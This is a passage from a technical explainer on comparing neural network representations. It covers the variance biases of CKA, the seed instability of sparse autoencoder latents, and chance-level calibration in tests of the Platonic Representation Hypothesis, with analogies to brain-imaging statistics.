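$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{3^2+3^2}{\sqrt{(9^2+1^2)(1^2+9^2)}} = \frac{18}{82} \approx 0.22 .$$

Now add a network C that has $3a$ and lacks $b$ altogether.

| Network | Activations | Is $a$ readable? | Is $b$ readable? | CKA with A |
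|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3a$, $b$ | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| B | $a$, $3b$ | Yes | Yes | 0.22 |
| C | $3a$ | Yes | No | 0.99 |

The network that lacks half of the information scores far higher than the one that has all of it. Linear regression would give A and B a perfect score because it can rescale each column, but that freedom also allows meaningless fits. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* to avoid such fits, and as a result CKA depends on variance.

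### Easy features take up more room

Trained networks give features unequal shares of a representation, even when they compute the features equally well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute several unrelated features, each with its own output. In the first experiment, the input was a row of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs.

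They then measured how much of the variance in the last layer before the output depended on each feature:

$$R_f^2 = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x)-w f(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x)\rVert^2},$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the centred activation vector, $f(x)$ is the value of the feature and $w$ is the best-fitting direction. A probe predicts the feature from the activations, whereas this formula predicts the activations from the feature, so a feature can be perfectly readable and still have a tiny share. The easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 percent, according to a later discussion of this work by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*.

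Part of the gap came from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's share kept growing long afterwards. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another part came from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. For example, there are several ways to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and each leaves different intermediate results in the activations. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted all variance related to its four inputs.

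A feature present in 10 percent of the training data also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of it. In transformers, features that came earlier in the output tended to get larger shares. But the bias sometimes favours harder features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to output an object's colour, texture and shape, the bias favoured colour, the easiest, in plain convolutional networks and shape, the hardest, in residual networks. With three objects in the image, it favoured colour and texture in the residual networks instead. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by scaling down easy features by a fixed amount.

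These shares distort comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which, like CKA, compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. They found that some networks that computed the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. *Representation biases*, also by Lampinen and colleagues, reports that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone, and very different from one trained on the hard feature alone. These results match networks A and C in the example.

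The researchers designed artificial tasks in which every feature had an equal role in the output. This makes it clear that features with equal roles can take up different amounts of the representation, but in ordinary training a feature's share may also reflect how useful it is.

### Changing the score without changing the outputs

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took a network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 85.9 percent accuracy and trained it further to reach chosen CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs. They could make all the layers look similar, with 85.5 percent accuracy, or dissimilar, with 85.4 percent. They also made the grid of scores look like a Christmas tree and a sword.

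Their theorem explains how this is possible. Copy a representation and move some of the inputs a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar x_S\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{D}, \qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of inputs that stay in place, at most one half, and $\bar x_S$ is their average activation vector. The $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions. If a single input stays in place and all the others move, centring makes this equivalent to moving only that input in the opposite direction. With 10,000 inputs, an input of typical length and $D = 10$, the limit is about 0.0003, so one outlier can remove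 nearly all of the measured similarity.

A shift in one layer's representation has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues tested this by moving the representations of one class of CIFAR-10 images away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted representations fell to nearly zero, although one linear classifier could still classify both with over 90 percent accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA, but it had to move much further.

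Davari and colleagues searched for changes that would alter CKA, and they acknowledge that some of these changes may not occur in many applications. They show that CKA can be low even when behaviour is identical, but not how often this happens between ordinary networks.

Language models can change in the same way. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained language models to have lower CKA with each other, in an attempt to make them learn different features. The CKA of their representations fell, but their outputs stayed very similar. CKA also stayed high between their gradients, which indicate how each representation should change to improve next-word prediction. The same training did change the gradients of image classifiers. The paper's explanation is that predicting text takes up so much of a model's capacity that rearranging the representation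 is easier than learning a different solution.

### Language models with a few dominant directions

CKA squares the variances, which gives the largest ones even more weight. If a researcher deletes some principal components from a representation, its CKA with the original is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}} .$$

*Geometric Stability* (2026) tested an artificial representation whose variances fell off gradually. Removing just the largest component lowered CKA from 1 to 0.273.

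The variance in real language models can be much more lopsided. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that, after the third block of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, 2 of the 768 dimensions hold 90 percent of the variance in the residual stream. By the formula above, deleting the other 766 would leave a CKA of at least 0.98. But even keeping the top eight dimensions, with about 95 percent of the variance, gave a perplexity of 3,441, meaning the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3,441 equally likely tokens. Deleting dimensions can therefore ruin the model's predictions while leaving CKA nearly perfect.

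*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) examined CKA between nearby layers of Llama 2 chat models. The rises and falls in CKA closely matched changes in the top three principal components, but did not match changes in the top ten.

Some researchers remove the dominant directions before comparing representations. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) drops the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA, and *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) removes leading principal components before comparing language models with brain recordings. This check is useful when both representations have the same dominant directions. It fails for networks A and B because removing the largest component leaves only $b$ in A and only $a$ in B, so CKA falls from 0.22 to 0.

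Rescaling every direction to the same variance would solve the problem in the example, but it would also give noise the same weight as information. For instance, *Representation biases* points out that at most two dimensions of the last layer can affect the answers in the small network with two outputs. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how irrelevant noise can lower the CKA score between otherwise identical representations even without this rescaling.

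### One concept, several latents

Counting the latents in a sparse autoencoder does not avoid the problem, even though a weak feature and a strong one can each have a latent. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, which favours strong features. Leaving out a feature with variance 9 adds nine times as much error as leaving out one with variance 1. A dictionary with room for only one feature would therefore learn $a$ from network A and $b$ from network B, and the two networks would appear to have nothing in common.

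The size of the dictionary also affects how many latents a concept gets. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a latent for mathematics may become one for algebra and one for geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L" in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Splitting is mostly harmless if researchers notice it, but it makes the number of latents a poor measure of how much information a model contains.

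Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues first described, is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents the word "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, $s$ for "starts with S" and $t$ for the word's other properties. With one latent for each direction, the dictionary has two active latents and a total activity of 2. It can instead represent the word with a single latent that has the direction $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ and an activity of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The reconstruction is the same but uses fewer latents and less total activity, so training that rewards sparsity favours it. The latent for "starts with S" is then inactive on "short", though it is active on most other words that start with S.

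Chanin and colleagues found this case in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. The latent for "short" pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", but it was so active that it added about as much of that direction as the main latent usually does. Removing the latent for "short" greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing everything in that latent except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

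They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. If a researcher compares two models with separate dictionaries, a latent that does not activate on "short" in only one of them could therefore look like information missing from that model.

### One model and two random seeds

Two dictionaries for the same model can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then matched the latents one to one to maximize the average similarity between partners. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine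 of at least 0.7 for both.

For a layer of Pythia 160M, dictionaries shared only 42 percent of their 32,768 latents, and for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of about 131,000. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of latents appeared in only one. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, and longer training increased that fraction. Unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

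If a researcher trained one dictionary on each of two models and found that 58 percent of the latents had no counterpart, the mismatch could therefore be no more than what is expected between two dictionaries trained on the same model. Conversely, dictionaries with the same starting values can look more alike than they should, which may have happened in McCann's comparison of Pythia copies. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about an earlier study that matched latents between layers of Gemma 2, because Google DeepMind had used one seed for all of those dictionaries.

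Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent recurred across them. They called a latent stable if at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries had a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5 percent did. They also compared types of dictionary with similar numbers of active latents.

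| Type of dictionary | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (a fixed number of latents per input) | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The L1 penalty produces many false chat-only latents in crosscoders, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments it gave the most reproducible dictionaries, along with worse reconstruction. Switching a crosscoder from L1 to BatchTopK may therefore make its latents depend more on the seed, although the experiments did not include crosscoders.

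Individual unstable latents had different directions in different seeds, but as a group they covered nearly the same part of the activation space, so they are not simply noise. Two dictionaries can describe the same plane equally well with different pairs of axes. In a simulation, dictionaries reliably recovered ordinary features but not 20 features that all lay in one plane. Removing unstable latents damaged next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity.

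They also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable, but automatic methods could still produce explanations that scored well. A latent's reappearance under new seeds is therefore stronger evidence that it reflects something the model learned than a convincing description of it.

### When unequal space is a real difference

A feature's variance can also affect how well the network itself performs. Suppose noise with a variance of 1 is added to each column of both networks. In A, signal then makes up 90 percent of the variance in the column for $a$, but only 50 percent in the column for $b$. In B, the percentages are reversed. Both networks still carry the same two features, but A is more likely to make mistakes about $b$, and B about $a$.

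Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found that flipping the network's answer about the hard feature took a smaller change to the activations than flipping its answer about the easy one. They also trained new classifiers on the network's representation, using labels that both features predicted equally well. When the features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. Unequal shares of a representation can therefore affect both how robust the network is and what new classifiers learn from the representation.

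Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed simple linear networks and found that two networks can compute the same function with different representations, or compute different functions with similar representations. Representations are much more constrained in networks that tolerate noise in their weights, and they must suit the task. If ordinary training favours such networks, a difference between their representations is more likely to reflect a difference in the functions they compute.

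*From Stories to Features* (2026) also provides some evidence from language models. It followed small changes along roughly 1,000 directions in each of several blocks and found that changes along high-variance directions survived the feed-forward layers better. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that variance itself protects a signal. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) reports that ignoring overall scale, as CKA does, made it harder to correctly order the relationships between several monkeys' brain regions and artificial networks. That result concerns the scale of a whole representation, not how its features divide the space.

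A small effect on a model's activations or raw token scores can still matter for its predictions. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) studied the last step of a language model, which turns its final activations into a score for each possible token. The directions that change these scores least have a disproportionately large effect on the prediction, partly because they help to separate the highest-scoring tokens.

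*Variance Is Not Importance* proposes that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. But it reports that sensitivity, averaged over tokens, is about the same in all 768 dimensions, which would make importance about as concentrated as variance. That conflicts with the finding that deleting low-variance directions damages the network. These directions may be decisive for particular tokens, which the average would not show. Variance is therefore a reasonable indication of how easily a feature is disturbed, but a poor measure of how much the network relies on it.

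### How far folding is a counterpart

A variance of 9 can come from one unit with activation $3a$ or from nine units with activation $a$ each. The table of similarities between inputs is identical in both cases, so CKA cannot distinguish them, much as grey matter volume cannot distinguish a thicker cortex from one with a larger surface area. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can drive CKA towards zero for networks that compute the same function.

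In both fields, researchers can mistake a difference in amount for a difference in content, but nothing in a network corresponds to the shape of a fold. A rotation of the residual stream can turn nine copies into one strong coordinate without changing what the network computes, whereas no change of coordinates turns a folded sheet into a thick one. The effect of folding also depends on which tissue lies close together, and units have no comparable neighbourhood.

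### Measuring presence, variance and use separately

Winkler and colleagues keep area and thickness as separate measures. Researchers comparing networks can similarly report, for each feature of interest, whether the information is present, how much variance it takes up and whether the network uses it. In the example, this would show that A and B both contain $a$ and $b$, but in different proportions, and that C lacks $b$.

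A probe tested on new inputs can show whether the information is present, but a network may pass a coarse test and fail a finer one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that, under its definition, similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser task derived from it. Asking which animal a picture shows therefore tells a researcher more than asking whether it shows a mammal. The formula for $R_f^2$ then gives the feature's share of the variance.

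Testing whether a model uses information requires changing the activations and watching the output, because a probe only shows that the information is present. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a small language model that did worse than chance on a forced-choice test involving names. One possible cause was a direction that encoded whether a name had appeared before, and a linear probe could find this information. But removing the direction lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290, and removing four times as much lowered it to 0.230, so the direction was not causing the errors.

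Interventions have limits too, as Lampinen and colleagues note in *Representation biases*. Researchers usually use methods that favour high-variance features to choose what to change, so they may never test an important feature with low variance. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that contribute to the same behaviour. Describing all of a network's behaviour first would help, but is feasible only for simple tasks. For a large language model, the three measurements work best when researchers know in advance which feature to look for.

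The same approach can test whether two latents are counterparts. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) matched latents from different seeds in two image models, removed each partner separately and compared the effects on the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners.

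Li also found a cheaper test, which compares what the two latents add to the activations. The relative error is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between their directions, $\rho$ measures how well their activity agrees across image patches and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activity. Two latents with $c=0.95$, $\rho=0.8$ and $r=1$ have an error of 0.48, well above the limit of 0.25, although their directions almost coincide. In the first set of test images, this rule wrongly predicted the result of the full test for at most 1.3 percent of pairs in any setting, compared with 3.4 percent for a rule based on the latents' directions alone.

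## Large models that appear to converge

Similarity scores can also be too high. A score can rise from one generation of models to the next only because the networks are larger and have more layers to compare. Such inflated scores have affected the evidence for the well-known claim that the representations of large models converge.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that, as networks grow and train on more varied data, their representations become more alike and approach a common statistical model of reality, even if one network is trained only on images and another only on text. The main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions, so each row held a picture in one representation and its caption in the other. For each row, the researchers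 listed the ten nearest neighbours in each representation and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The lists overlapped more when the language model was stronger.

### Chance similarity in wide networks

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider and deeper networks get higher scores on several widely used similarity measures even when their representations are unrelated.

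To see the effect of width, suppose that two networks with $d_x$ and $d_y$ units have activations that are unrelated random numbers, each with a variance of 1. The true covariance between any unit in one network and any unit in the other is zero. With only $n$ inputs, though, each estimated covariance misses zero by a little, and its square averages $1/(n-1)$. There are $d_xd_y$ such covariances in the table $C$, so

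$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_xd_y}{n-1}.$$

This sum is the numerator of linear CKA. For two networks of equal width $d$, the denominator is the same sum for a network compared with itself. It contains $d$ variances close to 1 and about $d^2$ covariances whose squares average about $1/n$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d^2/n}{d+d^2/n}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,000 inputs, unrelated networks score about 0.09 if they have 100 units and 0.5 if they have 1,000. With 100,000 inputs, the wider pair would score only 0.01. For unequal widths, the formula becomes

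$$\sqrt{\frac{d_x}{n+d_x}\cdot\frac{d_y}{n+d_y}} .$$

On 1,024 inputs, a vision model with 1,024 units would score 0.50 with an unrelated language model of the same width and 0.63 with one four times as wide. Chance alone can therefore make scores rise with the language model's width.

Real activations are less evenly spread than this. If a few directions account for most of the variance, the same calculation gives $D/(n+D)$, where $D$ is the effective number of dimensions from the theorem by Davari and colleagues. A layer with 4,096 units but a $D$ of 50 would have a chance score of 0.05 on 1,000 inputs. The number of units is still a useful rough guide to the chance score. When Gröger and colleagues compared trained vision models on the same 1,024 images, the score needed to exceed chance rose with the combined width of the two models ($r$ = 0.88).

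Width also inflates the scores of networks that really are similar. If the true CKA is $s$, the estimate in the simple equal-width case is about

$$\frac{s+d/n}{1+d/n}.$$

A true score of 0.25 would appear as 0.32 with 100 units and 0.63 with 1,000, again on 1,000 inputs.

Nearest-neighbour overlap hardly has this problem. Huh and colleagues divide the number of shared neighbours by $k$, the length of each list. If the two lists are unrelated, each neighbour on one has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being on the other, where $n$ is the number of inputs, so the expected overlap is also $k/(n-1)$. For ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01, whatever the width.

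### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 10 layers each give 100 pairs, and two with 32 layers each give 1,024. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 100 would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2.

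Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller. Still, Gröger and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the expected maximum stays below

$$\mu + 3\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $M$ is the number of layer pairs, $\mu$ is the average chance score and $\sigma$ describes its spread. In simulations with layers of pure noise, the highest CKA rose steadily as they went from 2 layers to 128. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so the two effects add up.

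### Calibration by shuffling

Their correction measures the chance level directly, with the following steps.

1. Compute the similarity $s$ of the two representations.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, so that each picture gets a random caption, and compute the similarity again. Repeat this 200 to 500 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the real one, and take the value at the 95th percentile as the threshold $c$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
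4. Rescale the real score, so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

Shuffling breaks only the link between picture and caption, leaving the width, the variances and the number of inputs unchanged. For example, a wide pair of models with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.52 gets a calibrated score of 0.17, and so does a narrow pair with a raw score of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.10.

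The rescaling is well justified in the simple case above. With 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs, chance gave a score of 0.5 and a true score of 0.25 appeared as 0.625. Rescaling recovers the true score, since $(0.625-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.25$. The actual threshold is slightly higher than the average chance score, so the calibrated score is a little lower.

Researchers who report the highest score among many layer pairs must calibrate that maximum. In each repetition, they apply one shuffle to all layers of a model, recompute the score of every layer pair and keep the highest. They set the threshold from these maxima. Calibrating each pair separately is not enough, because among 100 independent pairs at least one would pass its own 5 percent threshold by chance 99 percent of the time. Using the same shuffle for all layers also preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, so the correction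 is no stricter than necessary.

With 200 shuffles, the computation took only 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA on an old graphics card. It assumes that any caption could equally well have gone with any picture, so if the data contain several captions of each picture, researchers have to shuffle whole groups.

Two older corrections each address part of the problem. One, the debiased CKA of Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, removes the inflation that comes from comparing each input with itself. These self-comparisons form the diagonal of a similarity table and are large in any wide network, so even unrelated tables match there. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the remaining terms, which brings the chance score close to zero. In simulations, the debiased score nearly equalled the calibrated score, but the correction applies only to CKA and does not account for the search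 over layers.

Cui and colleagues addressed a different cause of false similarity. Two vision models may both place dark pictures near each other merely because the pictures are alike. The researchers used regression to remove the similarity already present in the inputs before comparing the networks. Shuffling can't do this because it breaks the shared effect of brightness along with everything else, which makes the real score look high by comparison.

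### Which trends survived

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original test with 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
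| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The figures for Procrustes come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. Calibration largely removed the trend on global measures, which use the similarities between all inputs, but hardly changed it on neighbour overlap. Among the global measures, the trend weakened less for linear CKA, which kept a correlation of 0.45, than for debiased CKA. Debiased CKA already corrects for width but still showed a clear trend before calibration, so the search over layers probably contributed a good deal to that trend.

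All 204 pairs were more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, so vision and language models do share some global structure. But the trend with model size vanished, so there is no longer support for the idea that this structure becomes more alike as models grow.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Their evidence about distances comes from a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs. It gave raw scores near 1 and calibrated scores near 0. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because such a narrow measure treats almost every input as similar only to itself. The two networks' similarity tables are then nearly blank off the diagonal, leaving little to compare.

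### Ten neighbours among millions

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 percent, which may not be very local. In a collection that small, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be some other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items. The overlap of ten neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone does not explain the drop.

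When neighbours were defined as the nearest 1 percent of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. In a collection of a million items, the trend with capability was present for the nearest 1 percent but absent for the nearest ten. The models evidently represent a picture of a car as similar to other cars, but differ in which of thousands of other cars they represent as most similar. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" similarity that survived calibration is coarse. Their conclusion is convincing, but it leaves open why calibration removed the trend from CKA and not from neighbour overlap, if both measure coarse structure.

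You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, offer an explanation. CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways at once, since it covers the whole collection and also depends on numerical similarities. They designed a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. It links all the inputs into one network using the shortest possible total length of connections, a minimum spanning tree. If $T_X$ and $T_Y$ are the sets of links for two representations, the score is

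$$\frac{\lvert T_X\cap T_Y\rvert}{n-1}.$$

After the same calibration, this score generally rose with model size, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. However, at least half of the tree's links are local, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour and each such link can serve at most two inputs. The two measures may therefore correlate so closely because they capture much the same thing.

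Their test of distances is more persuasive than the narrow version of CKA. It keeps the shared links but gives each a weight of

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lvert\log D_X-\log D_Y\rvert}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the rescaled lengths of the link in the two representations and a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. At $\tau=0.1$, a link that is 10 percent longer in one representation gets a weight of 0.39. At this setting, the calibrated neighbour overlap was 39 percent of its original value, and the tree score was 35 percent. A stricter rule has to lower the scores, but it also flattened the trend with model size on both measures. This supports the claim that models converge on relations more than on distances.

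### Newer models and better captions

The trend also depends on the models and captions. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pictures. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, recent models did not continue the earlier trend. Extending that trend predicted their similarity to vision models less accurately than using their average similarity.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the captions were part of the reason. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed, human-written ones. Calibration left the second figure at 0.66. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more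 than length. Skill at school mathematics was not significantly related to similarity. These tests again used 1,024 pictures at a time and ten neighbours, so they measure coarse agreement.

A poor caption can also create a false difference. Each caption mentions some things in a scene and omits others, and this variation acts as noise. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates it from the rest by using several captions of each scene. If $B$ is the covariance of what the captions of a scene have in common and $W$ is the covariance of what is peculiar to each, then averaging $r$ captions multiplies the true CKA by

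$$A(r)=\frac{\lVert B\rVert_F}{\lVert B+W/r\rVert_F}.$$

If $W$ equals $B$, the factor is 1/2 for one caption and 5/6 for five, so a true score of 0.6 would appear as 0.3 with one caption and 0.5 with five. In a test on 5,000 video clips, a prediction from two captions per clip was within 0.004 of the scores for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions.

The correction changed the ranking of models. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored higher than every language model with 7 billion. On the video clips, it fell behind the Pythia family after correction. The encoder had apparently been better at ignoring differences in wording, which is a real property but not the one in question. Shuffling can't detect this problem because it removes chance similarity but doesn't restore similarity lost to noise.

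Training can also affect similarity independently of size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies networks that learn to predict the representation of one view of something from another view. It proves that such networks learn the same representation up to a rotation, even from different kinds of data, if their training pairs relate the same states of the world. A text encoder of this kind with 109 million parameters matched vision models better than language models up to 660 times larger did.

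Even a real rise in similarity does not necessarily mean that the models have improved. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of networks on separate noisy samples of the same task. In the simplest case, a linear network with as much noise as signal, their formula predicts how strongly the two networks' learned directions correlate. The correlation is 0.17 with half as many examples as input dimensions, 0.09 with 1.1 times as many, and 0.8 with five times as many. More data can therefore make networks less similar before it makes them more similar. Across their experiments, networks that performed better on new data did not always have more similar representations.

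### Matching pictures to text without pairs

The strongest evidence of shared global structure comes from a test that does not depend on the size of a similarity score. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) matched a vision model's representation to a language model's without using any picture-caption pairs. Their program sorts each set of activations into 30 clusters and pairs the clusters to maximise CKA between their centres. It then alternates between matching individual items and fitting a rotation. VBM software does something similar when it registers two brains without landmarks.

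On average across 21 pairs of models, 15 percent of captions ended up closer to a picture than the picture's own caption did. Random matching would give 50 percent. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, achieves 0.06 percent. The method also matched small photographs to the correct class name out of ten 47 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by guessing.

Chance similarity between wide networks could not produce these results, because a meaningless rotation would leave each caption at a random rank. The match is coarse, as Koepke and colleagues would expect. It worked better for pairs of models with higher CKA, so CKA is informative as a global measure even though its values are inflated. These results do not show that the shared structure grows with model size, which is the part of the Platonic hypothesis that calibration weakened.

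### Head size and the search over voxels

Size also causes a problem in VBM, because people with larger heads tend to have more grey matter. Two groups that differ in head size can therefore differ in grey matter volume almost anywhere in the brain. Lambert and colleagues describe two ways to correct for this: including the volume inside the skull as another column of $X$ in the linear model, or dividing each person's values by it.

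Either adjustment changes the meaning of the result. If a person's head is 10 percent larger than average and the hippocampus is 5 percent larger, the hippocampus is large in absolute terms but about 5 percent smaller than expected for that head size. Lambert and colleagues point out that either fact may be of interest. They also note that the skull doesn't shrink with the brain, so adjusting for skull size doesn't hide a general loss of tissue.

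Network width, like head size in VBM, can be mistaken for the effect a researcher is looking for. But width inflates CKA through an estimation error that shrinks as the number of inputs grows, whereas a larger head holds more tissue however many people the study scans. Adjusting for width in a regression, as VBM studies do for head size, would also work poorly, because width and capability rise together within a family of models, leaving little independent variation from which to estimate the effect of capability. Shuffling avoids this problem because it measures the chance level separately for each pair of models.

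The search over layers has a much closer counterpart in the search over voxels. In a permutation test for VBM, researchers shuffle the group labels, repeat the test at every voxel and record the highest value in the map. After many shuffles, they set the threshold at the value that only 5 percent of these maxima exceed. Lambert and colleagues suggest permutation tests when the usual assumption of normally distributed errors is doubtful, but not for comparing a single patient with a control group.

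Calibrating the best layer pair is the same procedure with layer pairs in place of voxels. Gröger and colleagues credit it to a 1993 book by the statisticians Westfall and Young, and also cite Nichols and Holmes, whose 2002 primer explained permutation tests to brain-imaging researchers. The correction has long been familiar in brain imaging, but Gröger and colleagues say that nobody before them had used it in studies of representational similarity.

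The two fields differ more in how they handle many tests. Gröger and colleagues limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings, across their 204 model pairs. Lambert and colleagues advise against limiting it voxel by voxel. The choice matters little for the model pairs, since all of them passed.

### Similar to some degree

Shuffling group labels in VBM tests the assumption that two groups do not differ, so a significant result is evidence of a difference. Shuffling captions tests the assumption that two models are unrelated, and a significant result is evidence of some relation, which may be slight. Network C in the earlier example would pass this test easily, because it had a CKA of 0.99 with network A despite lacking half of A's information.

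A similarity score between two models is easier to interpret alongside the score for two models trained on the same kind of data. Herbst and colleagues found a neighbour overlap of just over 0.3 between vision and language models when the captions were detailed. That is more than the overlap between CLIP's picture and text representations, but well below the roughly 0.5 they found between two vision models or two language models.

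The size of this gap depends on the measure. Koepke and colleagues found that, with long captions, the similarity between vision and language models was 83 to 92 percent of the similarity between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent when measured by RSA, which compares the ranking of all distances. The agreement was concentrated in the high-variance directions that dominate CKA. RSA was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the top three directions in each model, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. These remaining directions were consistent among models of the same kind, so the differences between vision and language models were not just random noise.

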